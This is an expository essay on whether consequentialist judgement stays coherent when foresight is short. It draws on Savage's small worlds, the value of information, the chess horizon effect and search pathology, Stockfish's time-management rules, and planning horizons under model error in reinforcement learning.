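# Judging Actions by Their Consequences When Foresight Is Short

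## Judging actions by results that can be foreseen only in part

Consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who counted pleasure as the only good and pain as the only bad, and held that an act is right if no alternative would leave a better balance of the two. Consequences count no matter how far in the future they occur. An act may have effects for centuries, but the person who does it can usually foresee only a few days or years of them. The eight cases below concern whether it is still coherent for such a person to judge by consequences, and how much effort they should put into prediction before acting on what they have. The tools for answering these questions come from both moral philosophy and decision theory, the mathematical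 study of choice under uncertainty.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists usually rank uncertain acts by expected utility. The agent lists the outcomes that might follow an act, gives each a number for how good it would be (its utility), multiplies that number by the probability of the outcome given the act, and adds up the results. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, write it like this, with a for the act and s for an outcome:

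E[U | a] = Σₛ P(s | a) U(s)

Suppose a council can fund either a vaccination drive with a 30% chance of saving 100 lives and a 70% chance of saving none, or a clinic that will certainly save 20. If utility is the number of lives saved, the drive's expected utility is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30 and the clinic's is 20. Judged by expected utility, the drive is the better choice, even though it will probably save no one.

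The case for adding up in this way rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry gives three conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. First, the agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences are never circular. Second, if it prefers gamble A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Third, mixing two gambles with another gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two it prefers. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, extended the result to problems where the probabilities aren't given. An agent whose choices satisfy Savage's postulates acts as if it had its own probabilities.

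Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage's postulates require only that an agent's decisions be consistent with one another, not that the agent's probabilities be accurate. A gambler who feels lucky at roulette may satisfy every postulate, and so may someone with consistent but false expectations about the next century.

### Right acts and ways of choosing them

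Consequentialists disagree about whether to judge actions by their expected results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. Alice acted wrongly according to objective consequentialism, which judges actions by their actual results, though some who hold this view add that she deserves no blame. She did nothing wrong according to subjective versions, which use the results an agent foresees or expects. An intermediate standard uses the results an agent could have foreseen. In another example, Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing the rot on it, which he would have noticed if he had been paying attention. He is at fault if foreseeable results count, but not if only foreseen ones do. The foreseeability standard already requires some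 effort, since Bob is at fault under it because he didn't look.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, used "subjective" differently, for the view that whenever one faces a choice, one should try to work out which available act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. That is a rule about how to deliberate, and it is independent of whether actual or expected results make an act right. Railton says in a footnote that the paper's main arguments would also work with expected value. To avoid confusion, "objective" here refers to actual results and "subjective" to expected results, which will be the usual standard.

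A better pair of terms for discussing deliberation is "criterion of rightness" and "decision procedure". A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, and a decision procedure is the method an agent should use to choose an act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that objections based on the practical difficulty of applying utilitarianism fail because they confuse the two. Bentham had already written that nobody should expect people to run the full calculation before every moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws a comparison with investing. Total return is what makes a stock a good investment, but the best way to pick investments may be to buy an index fund and give it no further thought.

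I find this convincing against the charge that consequentialists must calculate all day.

It is a weaker answer to the worry about foresight. Somebody has to choose the procedure, and the case for index funds rests on a long record of returns. Nobody has a record of how rules of thumb perform over three hundred years, so calling one of them the best procedure over that period is itself a long-range forecast.

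### Two horizons

An agent's predictive horizon is how far ahead it can forecast more accurately than by guessing or using a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in past cases. Its planning horizon is the number of steps ahead it considers when choosing. Either horizon can be the longer one. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), describes a chess player at move 20 who looks for a won position by about move 30 and no further, even though the rules determine which positions could follow. By contrast, a family with a thirty-year mortgage plans across decades in which it cannot predict its own income.

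We can divide the value of an act into a near part, which the agent can estimate, and a far part, beyond its horizon, which it can't. An agent that must choose now has three ways to treat the far part.

A consequentialist can ignore an act's distant results. The Stanford entry on consequentialism sketches a theory that would support this, "proximate consequentialism", which counts only results of which the act is a proximate cause. Suppose a friend opens my gift of steak knives, is reminded by the pattern of something terrible her husband did, and stabs him. Most people would say that her act caused his death and mine did not, so the theory would not count his death in judging my act. Nobody seems to have developed the idea, and it departs a long way from traditional consequentialism, which counts every result for which the act was a necessary condition.

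A utilitarian can assume that the distant consequences of an action, which no one can foresee, cancel out. Someone might object that a parent who kills his children may be preventing mass murders they would have committed. A utilitarian can reply that the children were at least as likely to grow up to cure diseases, and much more likely to lead ordinary happy lives.

Someone judging an action can also use a summary estimate in place of its distant consequences, as a chess player does when scoring a position by the pieces left on the board.

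People easily confuse ignoring remote effects with claiming that they cancel, because both leave those effects out of the calculation. But the claim that they cancel means that their expected value is the same whichever act one chooses, and evidence can show this to be false.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage explained when a summary estimate is safe. He started from an idealised case in which a person makes only one decision in a lifetime, by choosing a complete policy now for every contingency. His proverb for this was "Look before you leap". He thought the principle "utterly ridiculous" when carried to its extreme, because the task is so far beyond human powers. People cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Instead, they cross bridges when they come to them, which for Savage means isolating a problem small enough that they can plan for every contingency within it.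 He called such a problem a small world, and the full problem the grand world.

In Savage's example, Jones has a thousand dollars and can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep the money. The convertible suits him only if he gets to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and either car would be a mistake if illness in the family caused a financial emergency. The simple analysis ignores these contingencies and treats the three options as definite enjoyments. Each "sure" consequence in its small world is a gamble in the grand world, and the analysis represents that gamble by a single number.

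Savage worked out the condition under which the small world's probabilities agree with those of the grand world. For any two consequences f and f′ in the small world, and any event B of positive probability that the small world recognises,

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

The average difference in value between any two prizes must be the same whichever of the small world's events occurs. An ordinary lottery meets this condition, because a car is worth the same to its winner whichever numbers are drawn.

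An invented example shows what happens otherwise. Jones can bet on sun or rain next summer, and the prize is a convertible. Sun and rain are equally likely, and the convertible is worth 10 in a sunny summer and 2 in a rainy one, so it is worth 6 on average. If the small world uses only this average, each bet is worth ½ × 6 = 3, and Jones should be indifferent between them. The full calculation gives ½ × 10 = 5 for the bet on sun and ½ × 2 = 1 for the bet on rain. The small world would give Jones these correct values only if Jones pretended that the chance of sun was 5/6. Savage uses the term "pseudo-microcosm" for a small world that satisfies all the postulates but may yield wrong probabilities like these.

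He thought the danger of being fooled by one was remote, but he was uneasy, and rightly so, because checking the condition requires knowing a good deal about the grand world, and the small world was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. He also could not offer general rules for choosing small worlds, and left the choice to judgement and experience.

*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) instead accepts that making more considerations explicit often changes the choice, and proposes letting agents enlarge their small worlds over time. It criticizes Savage for retreating to an ideal in which such changes can never happen. That is a little harsh on Savage, whose own condition shows how a small world can go wrong. The proposal is closer to what people actually do, but they still need to know when to stop enlarging their small worlds.

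*Making decisions in large worlds* defines a large world as one in which some possibilities cannot be dealt with before they arise. Binmore says that a game counts as a small world almost by definition, while Savage lists chess among the things nobody can look through in advance. The rules of chess settle every possibility, but there are too many to examine. In science, nobody can even list the possibilities. Binmore gives the example of Isaac Newton, whom no one would blame for not considering that velocities near the speed of light do not add in the ordinary way.

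### Three ways to be incoherent

Someone who calls consequentialist judgement incoherent when foresight is short could mean several things.

They could mean that the agent's preferences conflict at a single time. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with. Savage himself once gave inconsistent answers to a set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais put to him in Paris, and revised them when someone pointed out the inconsistency.

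They could mean that the agent's plans reverse over time, which is often fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality remarks that people change their minds, and a clash between yesterday's preference and today's does not prove irrationality. Binmore goes further and says that in a large world, an agent would be foolish not to think again when something happens whose implications it had not explored. A reversal is troubling when the agent can foresee it without expecting to learn anything, because the agent is then making plans it knows it will not keep.

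Or they could mean that the theory gives no verdict. An agent may neither prefer one option to another nor be indifferent between them, and decision theorists have built consistent systems that allow for this by not requiring every pair of options to be comparable. Savage also declined to compare acts whose expected utility is infinite or does not exist. A theory with such gaps can be consistent, but the gaps are little help to someone who has to act. Cluelessness, the lack of any justified view on which of two actions has the better total consequences, could leave a theory without a verdict in this way.

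A case can pass one of these tests and fail another, so each of the eight will face all three.

### What it is worth to look further

Savage's best-known example is about an omelet. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first and have a saucer to wash.

Suppose an omelet's utility is the number of eggs in it, and the sixth egg has a 1 in 10 chance of being rotten. Breaking the egg into the bowl gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, since a rotten egg ruins the whole omelet. Throwing it away gives 5. With the saucer, the cook uses the egg if it is good and discards it if it is bad, which gives 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. The gain over the best choice without looking, 5.9 − 5.4 = 0.5, is the value of information, which is the expected benefit of choosing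 after learning something instead of before. The cook should use the saucer if washing it is less trouble than half an egg is worth.

At a 1 in 100 chance of rot, looking is worth 0.05 of an egg. It is worth most at 1 in 6, where using the bowl and using the bin have the same expected result and using the saucer adds five-sixths of an egg. If the egg is certainly rotten, looking is worth nothing, because the cook would throw it away regardless. Information has value for a decision only if it might change the decision. The calculation also assumes that the cook has a saucer and knows beforehand what it might show. People forecasting the remote future often have no way to check before they act and don't know what a check might show.

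Sometimes the only way to learn more before acting is to think. Savage imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Strictly, the theory requires them to compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. He wondered whether a theory could allow for such costs, and suspected that trying would lead to paradox. (The gain from a further step of thought is the value of computation, which is covered under the chess case.) Railton describes a related regress, in which I must decide how long to deliberate before I start, and before that how long to spend on deciding that, and so on. He proposes developing standing habits that give a choice more or less time according to its importance, its predictability and the information available. This works for shoelaces and morning classes, where experience has shaped the habits, but it is less clear what should shape them for a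 choice whose main effects come after everyone involved is dead.

Because thinking takes time and effort, Simon proposed a different standard, bounded rationality, meaning rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power an agent actually has. In his example, a house seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it, without working out the best possible sale. Simon called this satisficing. Later theorists disagreed about how much of expected utility to keep. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) list approaches that trade utility off against the computation required, and others that abandon general principles of optimality for a collection of simple rules.

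The cases are ordered by what limits foresight. In chess the limit is too little computation, and for a machine that plans ahead it is a faulty model of its surroundings. The planners of the Thames flood defences have forecasts that become less reliable further into the future. For the founder of a firm, the results depend on what other people will agree to. The next two cases are sparing a life, where there is no evidence about the remote effects, and giving bed nets, where the evidence conflicts. The effects of a gift meant for the far future may fade away before then. The last case is choosing a cause when nobody has thought of some of the consequences.

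## Chess: how long to think when the end of the game is out of sight

In chess, the only obstacle to foresight is the amount of calculation required. Both players see the whole board, there are no dice, and the rules determine where every sequence of moves leads. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, every position is worth one of those numbers under perfect play. Players can rarely search far enough to find out which. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 900 possible sequences for the next two moves, one by each side, and 729 million for the next six.

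A chess player is uncertain about the consequences of rules they already know, like Savage's person betting on a remote digit of π. When a player values a move at 0.6 before finishing the calculation, the number means roughly that moves that looked like this at the same stage of thinking have gone on to score 0.6 of a point on average.

### Searching a tree of moves

A chess program treats the possible continuations as a tree, in which each position is a fork and each move a branch. In principle, it could always find a best move by starting from the finished games at the tips and working backwards through the whole tree, assuming each side always picks the move that is best for itself. Programmers call this minimax, because one player maximises the score and the other minimises it.

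The full game tree of chess is far too large to search, so programs search to a limited depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one player). At that depth they apply an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is without searching further. A simple one counts material, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, credit the method to the mathematician Claude Shannon and illustrate it with a small tree. Suppose I have two moves. After the first, my opponent can choose between positions scored at −5 and 2, and will choose −5. After the second, my opponent can choose between 3 and 1, and will choose 1. I should play the second move, because 1 is better for me than −5.

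An inaccurate evaluation function can still produce good moves. Zuckerman and colleagues describe experiments on the endgame of king and rook against king, in which deeper search made the scores less accurate but improved the choice of moves. The errors were similar for all the moves being compared, so the moves were still ranked correctly. Savage's condition for a safe small world also concerned differences in value between options, and an error that is the same for every option doesn't change those differences.

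### The horizon effect

An error is more dangerous when it affects only some moves. Hans Berliner, a world champion of correspondence chess who became a computer scientist, named the best-known example the horizon effect. A program facing an unavoidable loss may find a move that delays the loss beyond its search depth, so its score for that line doesn't include the loss.

Berliner's doctoral thesis gives a position in which White is to move and the program searches three plies. At the end of each line it runs a quiescence search, which follows captures until the position is quiet, so that it doesn't count the pieces halfway through an exchange. A black pawn is attacking White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but a second pawn then advances to c4 and traps it. The three-ply search is deep enough to reveal this, so the program tries something else.

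The program finds that it can push a pawn to e5, attacking a knight. Black's best reply is to capture the pawn. The bishop then retreats to b3, which completes the three plies. Black's next move would be the same advance to c4, but the quiescence search skips it because it isn't a capture. The program therefore scores the line as a pawn lost and a bishop saved. On its next turn the threat is still there, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay it again. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, turning a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

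Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, shows an endgame that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s gave up four pawns in succession to save the rook, and only drew. Current programs find a forced win in a second or two.

Berliner also described the opposite error, in which a program takes a small gain now because a larger one would arrive after its search ends. In one of the thesis's examples, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. White could make two quiet bishop moves first and then force the pawn through without letting Black give up a knight for it. A program that searches only three plies pushes the pawn at once, which allows Black to give up the knight and leaves White with the difficult task of checkmating with a bishop and knight. Berliner wanted programs to treat such a pawn as a lasting advantage and to compare the ways of using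 it before acting.

A deeper search only moves the problem. Some programs of the time checked each promising line two plies further, which exposed threats that took one move to carry out but missed those that took two. Berliner's remedy was to apply the same rules to the main search and the quiescence search, so that the program would not lose track of a threat when it passed from one to the other.

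In Berliner's position, the consequences beyond the search depth count against the move the program selects, because it compares many moves and selects the one that leaves the loss uncounted. The same thing can happen to anyone who compares many plans by their visible results, since a plan that merely postpones its harm will tend to rank near the top.

The program passes one test of coherence because it ranks all its moves by a single number, so its preferences are never circular. But it revises its assessment of the bishop turn after turn, always for the worse. These reversals should worry us because anyone who has watched the program can predict the next one.

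### When looking further makes play worse

Looking further ahead usually helps, but it can make the outcome worse. Liu (2016), in *Preference at First Sight*, gives an example with no opponent. Alice chooses left or right twice. Her favourite outcome is right-right, followed by left-left, then right-left, then left-right. If she can see only left-right and right-left at the start, she goes right because she prefers right-left. At the second step she discovers right-right and takes it. If she can also see left-left at the start, she goes left because it is the best outcome in view, and she ends up with her second choice.

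Alice was unlucky, because if all 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes are equally likely, the wider view leads her to her favourite in 20 of them and the narrow view in 18. Liu proves that seeing further can improve the result, worsen it or leave it unchanged, while complete sight guarantees the best outcome. Liu also shows that short sight does as well as complete sight exactly when two conditions hold. First, the agent can always see the next step towards a best outcome. Second, wherever the view ends partway along a path to a best outcome, the agent ranks the position there at least as high as everything else at the edge of the view, and ties it only with positions that also lead to a best outcome. Checking these conditions requires already knowing the best path, a drawback that Savage's condition shared.

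In some games, deeper search makes play worse on average. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that for an infinite class of game trees, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random. The cause is easiest to see in a simplified case from Zuckerman and colleagues. An evaluation function labels every position a win or a loss, and each label has a probability e, say 0.1, of being wrong. A player with two moves can apply the function to the present position, with an error rate of e, or look one ply ahead and label the position after each move.

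| The true position | How looking one ply ahead goes wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both moves win | Both labels are wrong | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| One move wins | The win looks like a loss, and the loss is labelled correctly | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Both moves lose | At least one label is wrong | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |

Looking ahead lowers the error rate except where every move loses. There, one mistaken label is enough to make a lost position look won, because minimax takes the highest score available. With ten losing moves instead of two, the error rate would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Any game that either player can win contains positions in which every move loses, so Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that every such game has positions where it is better not to look ahead.

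In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found in simulations that deeper search is more likely to do harm when there are many moves at each turn, when the evaluation function gives only a few different scores, and when neighbouring positions have unrelated values. In tests on real games, deeper search did harm in between 5.5% and 9.2% of the positions in their chess endgames, and in 19.7% of those in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game for one person. In the African board game kalah, it did harm throughout when players had enough moves to choose from. In chess as a whole, programs that search deeper have almost always played better. Neighbouring chess positions tend to have similar values, since a player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead after the next move.

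A player who knew how unreliable each estimate was still could not expect to do worse by making an extra calculation that took no time or effort, because they could ignore the result. The harm comes from treating estimates as true values. Zuckerman and colleagues changed minimax to track the likely error alongside each score, and to use the shallower estimate where searching deeper would increase the error. In their experiments, the modified program showed no pathology, even in games where ordinary minimax did.

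### What a step of thinking is worth

A chess player usually has limited time to think. In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess search by how much each calculation was expected to improve the choice of move. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into working programs. Their paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) treated a search step as an action like any other. The value of computation is how much a step is expected to improve the final choice, minus the disadvantage of having less time left.

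Suppose that the best move so far has value α, and that the player is considering a calculation about some other move. Let p(x) be the probability density of that move's estimated value once the calculation is done. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected benefit, before the cost of time comes off, as

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x greater than α

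Results below α add nothing, because the player would stay with the original move.

Suppose a player values move A at exactly 0.50 and move B at an expected 0.45, with a normally distributed uncertainty about B whose standard deviation is 0.10. Without further thought, the player should choose A. A calculation that revealed B's true value would have a 31% chance of showing that B is better, by 0.064 on average. Multiplying the two gives 0.0198, so the calculation is worth about a fiftieth of a game. The player should do it if the time it takes would be worth less than that later in the game, and otherwise play A at once.

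The value of the calculation depends heavily on how uncertain the player is about B. With a standard deviation of 0.20 the calculation is worth 0.057, and with 0.02 it is worth almost nothing, since B would have to be two and a half standard deviations better than expected to overtake A. If the player is sure that two moves are almost equally good, it isn't worth thinking about which is better, however important the game.

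Russell's program repeats this reasoning at every step, carrying out the calculation with the highest net value until no calculation has a positive net value. It then plays the move that looks best. Russell tested it at Othello against a standard minimax program with the same evaluation function. When the standard program searched two plies, each won 8 games, and Russell's program examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against a six-ply search, Russell's program won 6 games to 2 and examined 76,371 positions to 4,640,323, about a sixtieth as many. Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger. The position counts also leave out the time spent deciding which positions to examine, but the reduction is large enough to leave plenty of room for that overhead.

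The method can undervalue thinking because it treats each step as the last. Suppose that B stands at 0.45 and each step of thought moves the estimate up or down by 0.04, with equal probability. One step can raise B only to 0.49, which is still below A, so the method values the step at zero. But there is a 1 in 4 chance that two steps will both go up and take B to 0.53, which is 0.03 above A. A plan to take a second step only if the first raises B is therefore worth ¼ × 0.03 = 0.0075. The plan uses one and a half steps on average, so it is worthwhile if the time spent on each step is worth less than 0.005. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that whenever this one-step rule calls for more thinking, so does the best possible policy. The rule can therefore err only by stopping too early.

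They also prove that the best policy's expected number of thinking steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the example with A and B, perfect information is worth 0.0198, so at a cost of 0.001 per step the player should expect to take no more than about 20 steps.

That is an average, and a particular decision can take longer. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the second option, losing a little utility each time. One success followed by one failure returns the agent to its original beliefs, so if the first simulation was worth running, another is too. Even an ideal agent may therefore occasionally lose more utility by deliberating than the decision was worth, though long runs of this kind are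 very unlikely.

A chess player can thus use expected utility to decide both which move to play and when to stop thinking. But the player needs to know how large the evaluation function's errors tend to be, and the theory doesn't provide that number. For Othello, Russell and Wefald got it from statistics on the game.

### A chess engine's stopping rule

The strongest programs use a cruder method. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, searches one ply (a single move by one side) deep, then two, then three, and after each round decides whether to continue. It starts with a time budget for the move, based on how much time is left on its clock. A 2025 version of the code then multiplies that budget by several factors.

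One factor depends on the score. It ranges from 0.58 to 1.68 and is higher if the position looks worse than it did earlier in the search or on the previous turn. Another depends on how long the current best move has been in the lead. If it has led for more than eight rounds, the budget falls by more than half. A third counts how often the best move has changed, and the weight of each change halves with every further round. When the engine runs on a single processor thread, one change in the latest round nearly triples the budget.

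Stockfish stops searching when it has used up the adjusted budget. It can stop after about two thirds of the budget if at least 97% of the positions it has examined follow from one move, a sign that the alternatives were quick to refute. If there is only one legal move, it stops within half a second, which is for the benefit of people watching, according to a comment in the code. An older version of its time controls limited each move to 80% of the remaining time.

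*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (Ben_West, 2026) gives an example of the rule in an argument about consequences that nobody has thought of. In the sixteenth round of a search, the best move changes from a knight move to a bishop move, and the engine extends the search. In the eighteenth round, the knight move becomes best again. By the twentieth, it has led for three rounds in a row, and the engine plays it.

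This rule treats a best move that keeps changing as a sign that a further step is valuable, without calculating that value. The changes suggest that the leading moves are close and their estimates unsettled, as when B's value was near A's and uncertain. But this sign can be misleading. In Berliner's position, a three-ply program could have settled firmly on the pawn push, only because every line it examined had the same blind spot.

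### How far people look ahead

People cannot examine millions of positions, but they can look many moves ahead when there are few alternatives to consider. Berliner discusses a combination that a former world champion played while facing 20 opponents at once. It begins with a queen sacrifice and ends in checkmate 19 plies later. Programs of the time considered ten or more moves at each turn and could search about five plies ahead, which already meant 100,000 lines. Berliner thought that 99% of chess masters would find the combination, because most of Black's replies are forced and the line has few branches. The hard part was thinking of chasing the king up the board.

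In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues measured how far ahead people plan in a simpler game than chess, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a model to each person's moves, in which the player scores positions by simple features, searches the promising lines and sometimes overlooks something. According to the fitted models, stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and among people playing on their phones. Nobody can observe planning depth directly, so the result depends on the model, but it does separate looking further ahead from judging positions better.

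Russek et al. (2025) asked whether experts also learn when to think longer. Most earlier research used laboratory tasks, which are poorly suited to studying expertise, so they studied online chess. They estimated the benefit of thinking in each position by comparing how well a computer did with a deep search and with a shallow one. Players thought longer in positions where the deep search helped more, and this pattern was stronger among better players. This is roughly what people should do according to Russell and Wefald's theory. The result doesn't show that players estimate the value of thinking, since they might just slow down when a position looks complicated.

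An economist can also infer from people's choices how much they would give up to avoid thinking further. Diasakos (2009), in *Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems*, considers a person who takes a payoff of 5 when looking four steps ahead would have revealed a plan with an expected payoff of 11.25. If the choice was rational, avoiding the effort of looking that far must have been worth at least 6.25 to the person. This method can excuse almost any mistake by assuming that thinking took enough effort. Diasakos answers that the theory can be tested, because it predicts that the same person will look further if the reward for doing so becomes large enough.

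### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a further step also takes time, so the regress Railton described in moral deliberation arises in chess as well. *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, a 1991 paper by the economist Barton Lipman, is about this regress. If a choice were rational only when the agent had optimised at every level, nobody could choose rationally.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) acknowledges that finding the best possible sequence of calculations is intractable, but argues that giving some thought to what to calculate can be better than giving it none or trying to choose perfectly. The one-step rule, for example, is known to stop too early and doesn't account for the computation needed to apply it, yet programs that use it have beaten programs that don't. A player can therefore benefit from one level of reflection without having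 shown that one level is ideal.

Satisficing, Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option, avoids the calculation. Ortega and colleagues point out that one can tell whether an option is good enough by examining it alone, but must examine all the others to know that it is the best. They simulated a search for a good option among a million and found that each increase in effort produced a smaller improvement. The effort required did not depend on the number of options, as long as good ones were equally common. The standard for an acceptable option is hard to set. Simon suggested raising it when acceptable options are easy to find and lowering it when they are scarce, which requires several attempts but no theory of optimal search.

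Alternatively, someone can work out a rule in advance for how long to think. Stockfish's developers did this, so its formula takes almost no time to apply. A program can also learn its own rule. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats thinking as a kind of game. The agent's beliefs are the state of play, and each move is either a calculation, which carries a penalty, or a decision to stop and act. An agent can practise this game until it has a good policy, then follow that policy without working out afresh how long to think. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same principle to AI systems that write out their reasoning before they answer, training them to leave out steps that aren't worth the extra computation.

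These answers to the regress are legitimate if a decision procedure can be justified by its results, without the agent having to justify it again each time. This is possible in chess because games end and there are a great many of them. According to a comment in Stockfish's code, anyone who changes certain settings should test them in long games first. A procedure for a choice that comes only once can't be tested this way.

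## A machine that plans ahead with an inaccurate model

A chess program searches with the true rules of the game, but a robot usually has no such rules for its surroundings. It can use experience to learn a model, which is a program that predicts the next state, given the current state and an action. To look several steps ahead, the robot feeds each predicted state back into the model to make the next prediction, so an error in the first prediction affects all the later ones.

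Such a robot usually plans a few steps, takes only the first, observes what happened and plans again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control, because the end of the plan moves forward with each step. Each plan starts from a new observation, so errors in earlier predictions don't accumulate, but every plan still relies on the same faulty model.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

A moving horizon can make an agent inconsistent even if its model is perfect. Suppose an agent counts only rewards from the current period and the next two, and someone owes it 5 units, payable at time 3. At time 0 the agent counts rewards up to time 2, so it treats the debt as worthless and pays 1 to swap it for 3 units at time 2. At time 1 it counts rewards up to time 3, so it prefers the original 5 to the 3 and pays 1 to swap back. It ends up with 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, when it could have had 5 by refusing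 both swaps.

The agent always ranks its options by one number, so its preferences never conflict at a single time, but they do conflict over time. This conflict is troubling because the agent learned nothing between the two offers. If it had thought at time 0 that the debtor would default, and found out at time 1 that the debtor was reliable, the same two swaps would be an ordinary change of mind.

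An agent that predicted its own choices would avoid this loss, but only if it knew that the second offer was coming. At time 0 it would foresee paying 1 now and 1 more at time 1, with nothing in return before its horizon, and it would refuse the first offer.

Exponential discounting removes the problem. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The 3 units always arrive one step before the 5, so the agent prefers the 3 if 3 > 5γ, or γ < 0.6, and prefers the 5 if γ is above 0.6. This preference is the same at time 0 and time 1, so no value of γ would lead the agent to pay for both swaps. With γ at 0.9, for example, the debt is worth 0.9³ × 5 ≈ 3.6 at time 0 and the swap is worth 0.9² × 3 − 1 ≈ 1.4, so the agent keeps the debt.

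The agent can also keep its short horizon and add an evaluation function at the cut-off, as chess programs do. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that learns to control simulated robots and scores a plan of H steps as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴV

where the r's are the predicted rewards for the H steps and V is a learned estimate of the value of everything after them. For the agent with the debt, even a poor estimate would do. The first swap brings 3 − 1 = 2, so the agent will refuse it as long as it values the debt at more than 2. If it values the debt at less than 2, the reversal comes back.

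### Caring less about the future and seeing less of it

An agent might discount a later reward because it cares less about later rewards, or because it trusts its predictions of them less. Giving the agent a better model would reveal which. An agent that merely saw too little would start to plan further ahead, while one that cared less would go on giving later rewards the same low weight. A classical utilitarian, who counts consequences no matter how far in the future they occur, can discount only for the second reason. (A constant risk that everything will end gives the same formula. If there is a 1% chance of that at each step, the expected value of a reward falls by a factor of 0.99 with every step of delay, but this is just ordinary expected utility.)

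Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separated the two reasons by using two discount factors. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and sets the true weight of later rewards. The planning factor is part of the agent's method of choosing and can be lower. The two factors express numerically the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. For example, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) point out in *POMRL* that researchers usually judge a program that plays Atari games by its total score, with no discounting, but train it with a discount factor below 1.

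A discount factor γ corresponds to an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. A factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps and a factor of 0.99 gives 100. Steps beyond the horizon still count, and at 0.9 they carry about 35% of the total weight. Some planning programs nevertheless use the effective horizon as a cut-off.

### How far to plan with a faulty model

If the model is accurate, planning with a lower discount factor than the true one can save computation but gives a worse plan. Jiang and colleagues showed that if the agent has estimated its model from limited data, the shorter horizon can also give a better plan.

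They considered an environment with a finite number of states and actions. The agent tries each action n times in each state, takes the frequencies of what follows as probabilities, and plans as if these were exact. Its planning loss is the gap in value between the best possible policy and the one it chooses, from the starting state where this gap is largest. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.) Both policies are judged in the true environment with the evaluation factor γₑ. If the agent knows the rewards and plans with a factor γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most

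R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest reward available in one step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that would be best under some possible set of transition probabilities.

The formula is easier to read in terms of effective horizons. Let H be the planning horizon, Hₑ the evaluation horizon and ε the square root. The bound is then

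R(Hₑ − H) + 2RH²ε

The first part is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which falls steadily as the agent plans further ahead. The second part is the loss from the model's errors, which grows with the square of the planning horizon. If Π stayed the same, the bound would be lowest at H = 1/(4ε). Since ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, an agent would need four times as much data to justify doubling its horizon.

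Π also grows with the horizon. With a discount factor of 0 and no ties between rewards, the only policy that can be best is to take the largest immediate reward, so the model's errors can't affect the choice. As the factor rises, more policies become best under some model. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be best once the factor is close enough to 1. The more policies there are to choose from, the more likely the model's errors are to make a bad one look best. Statisticians call this overfitting. A program in Berliner's chess position makes a similar mistake when it picks the one move whose harm it has failed to count.

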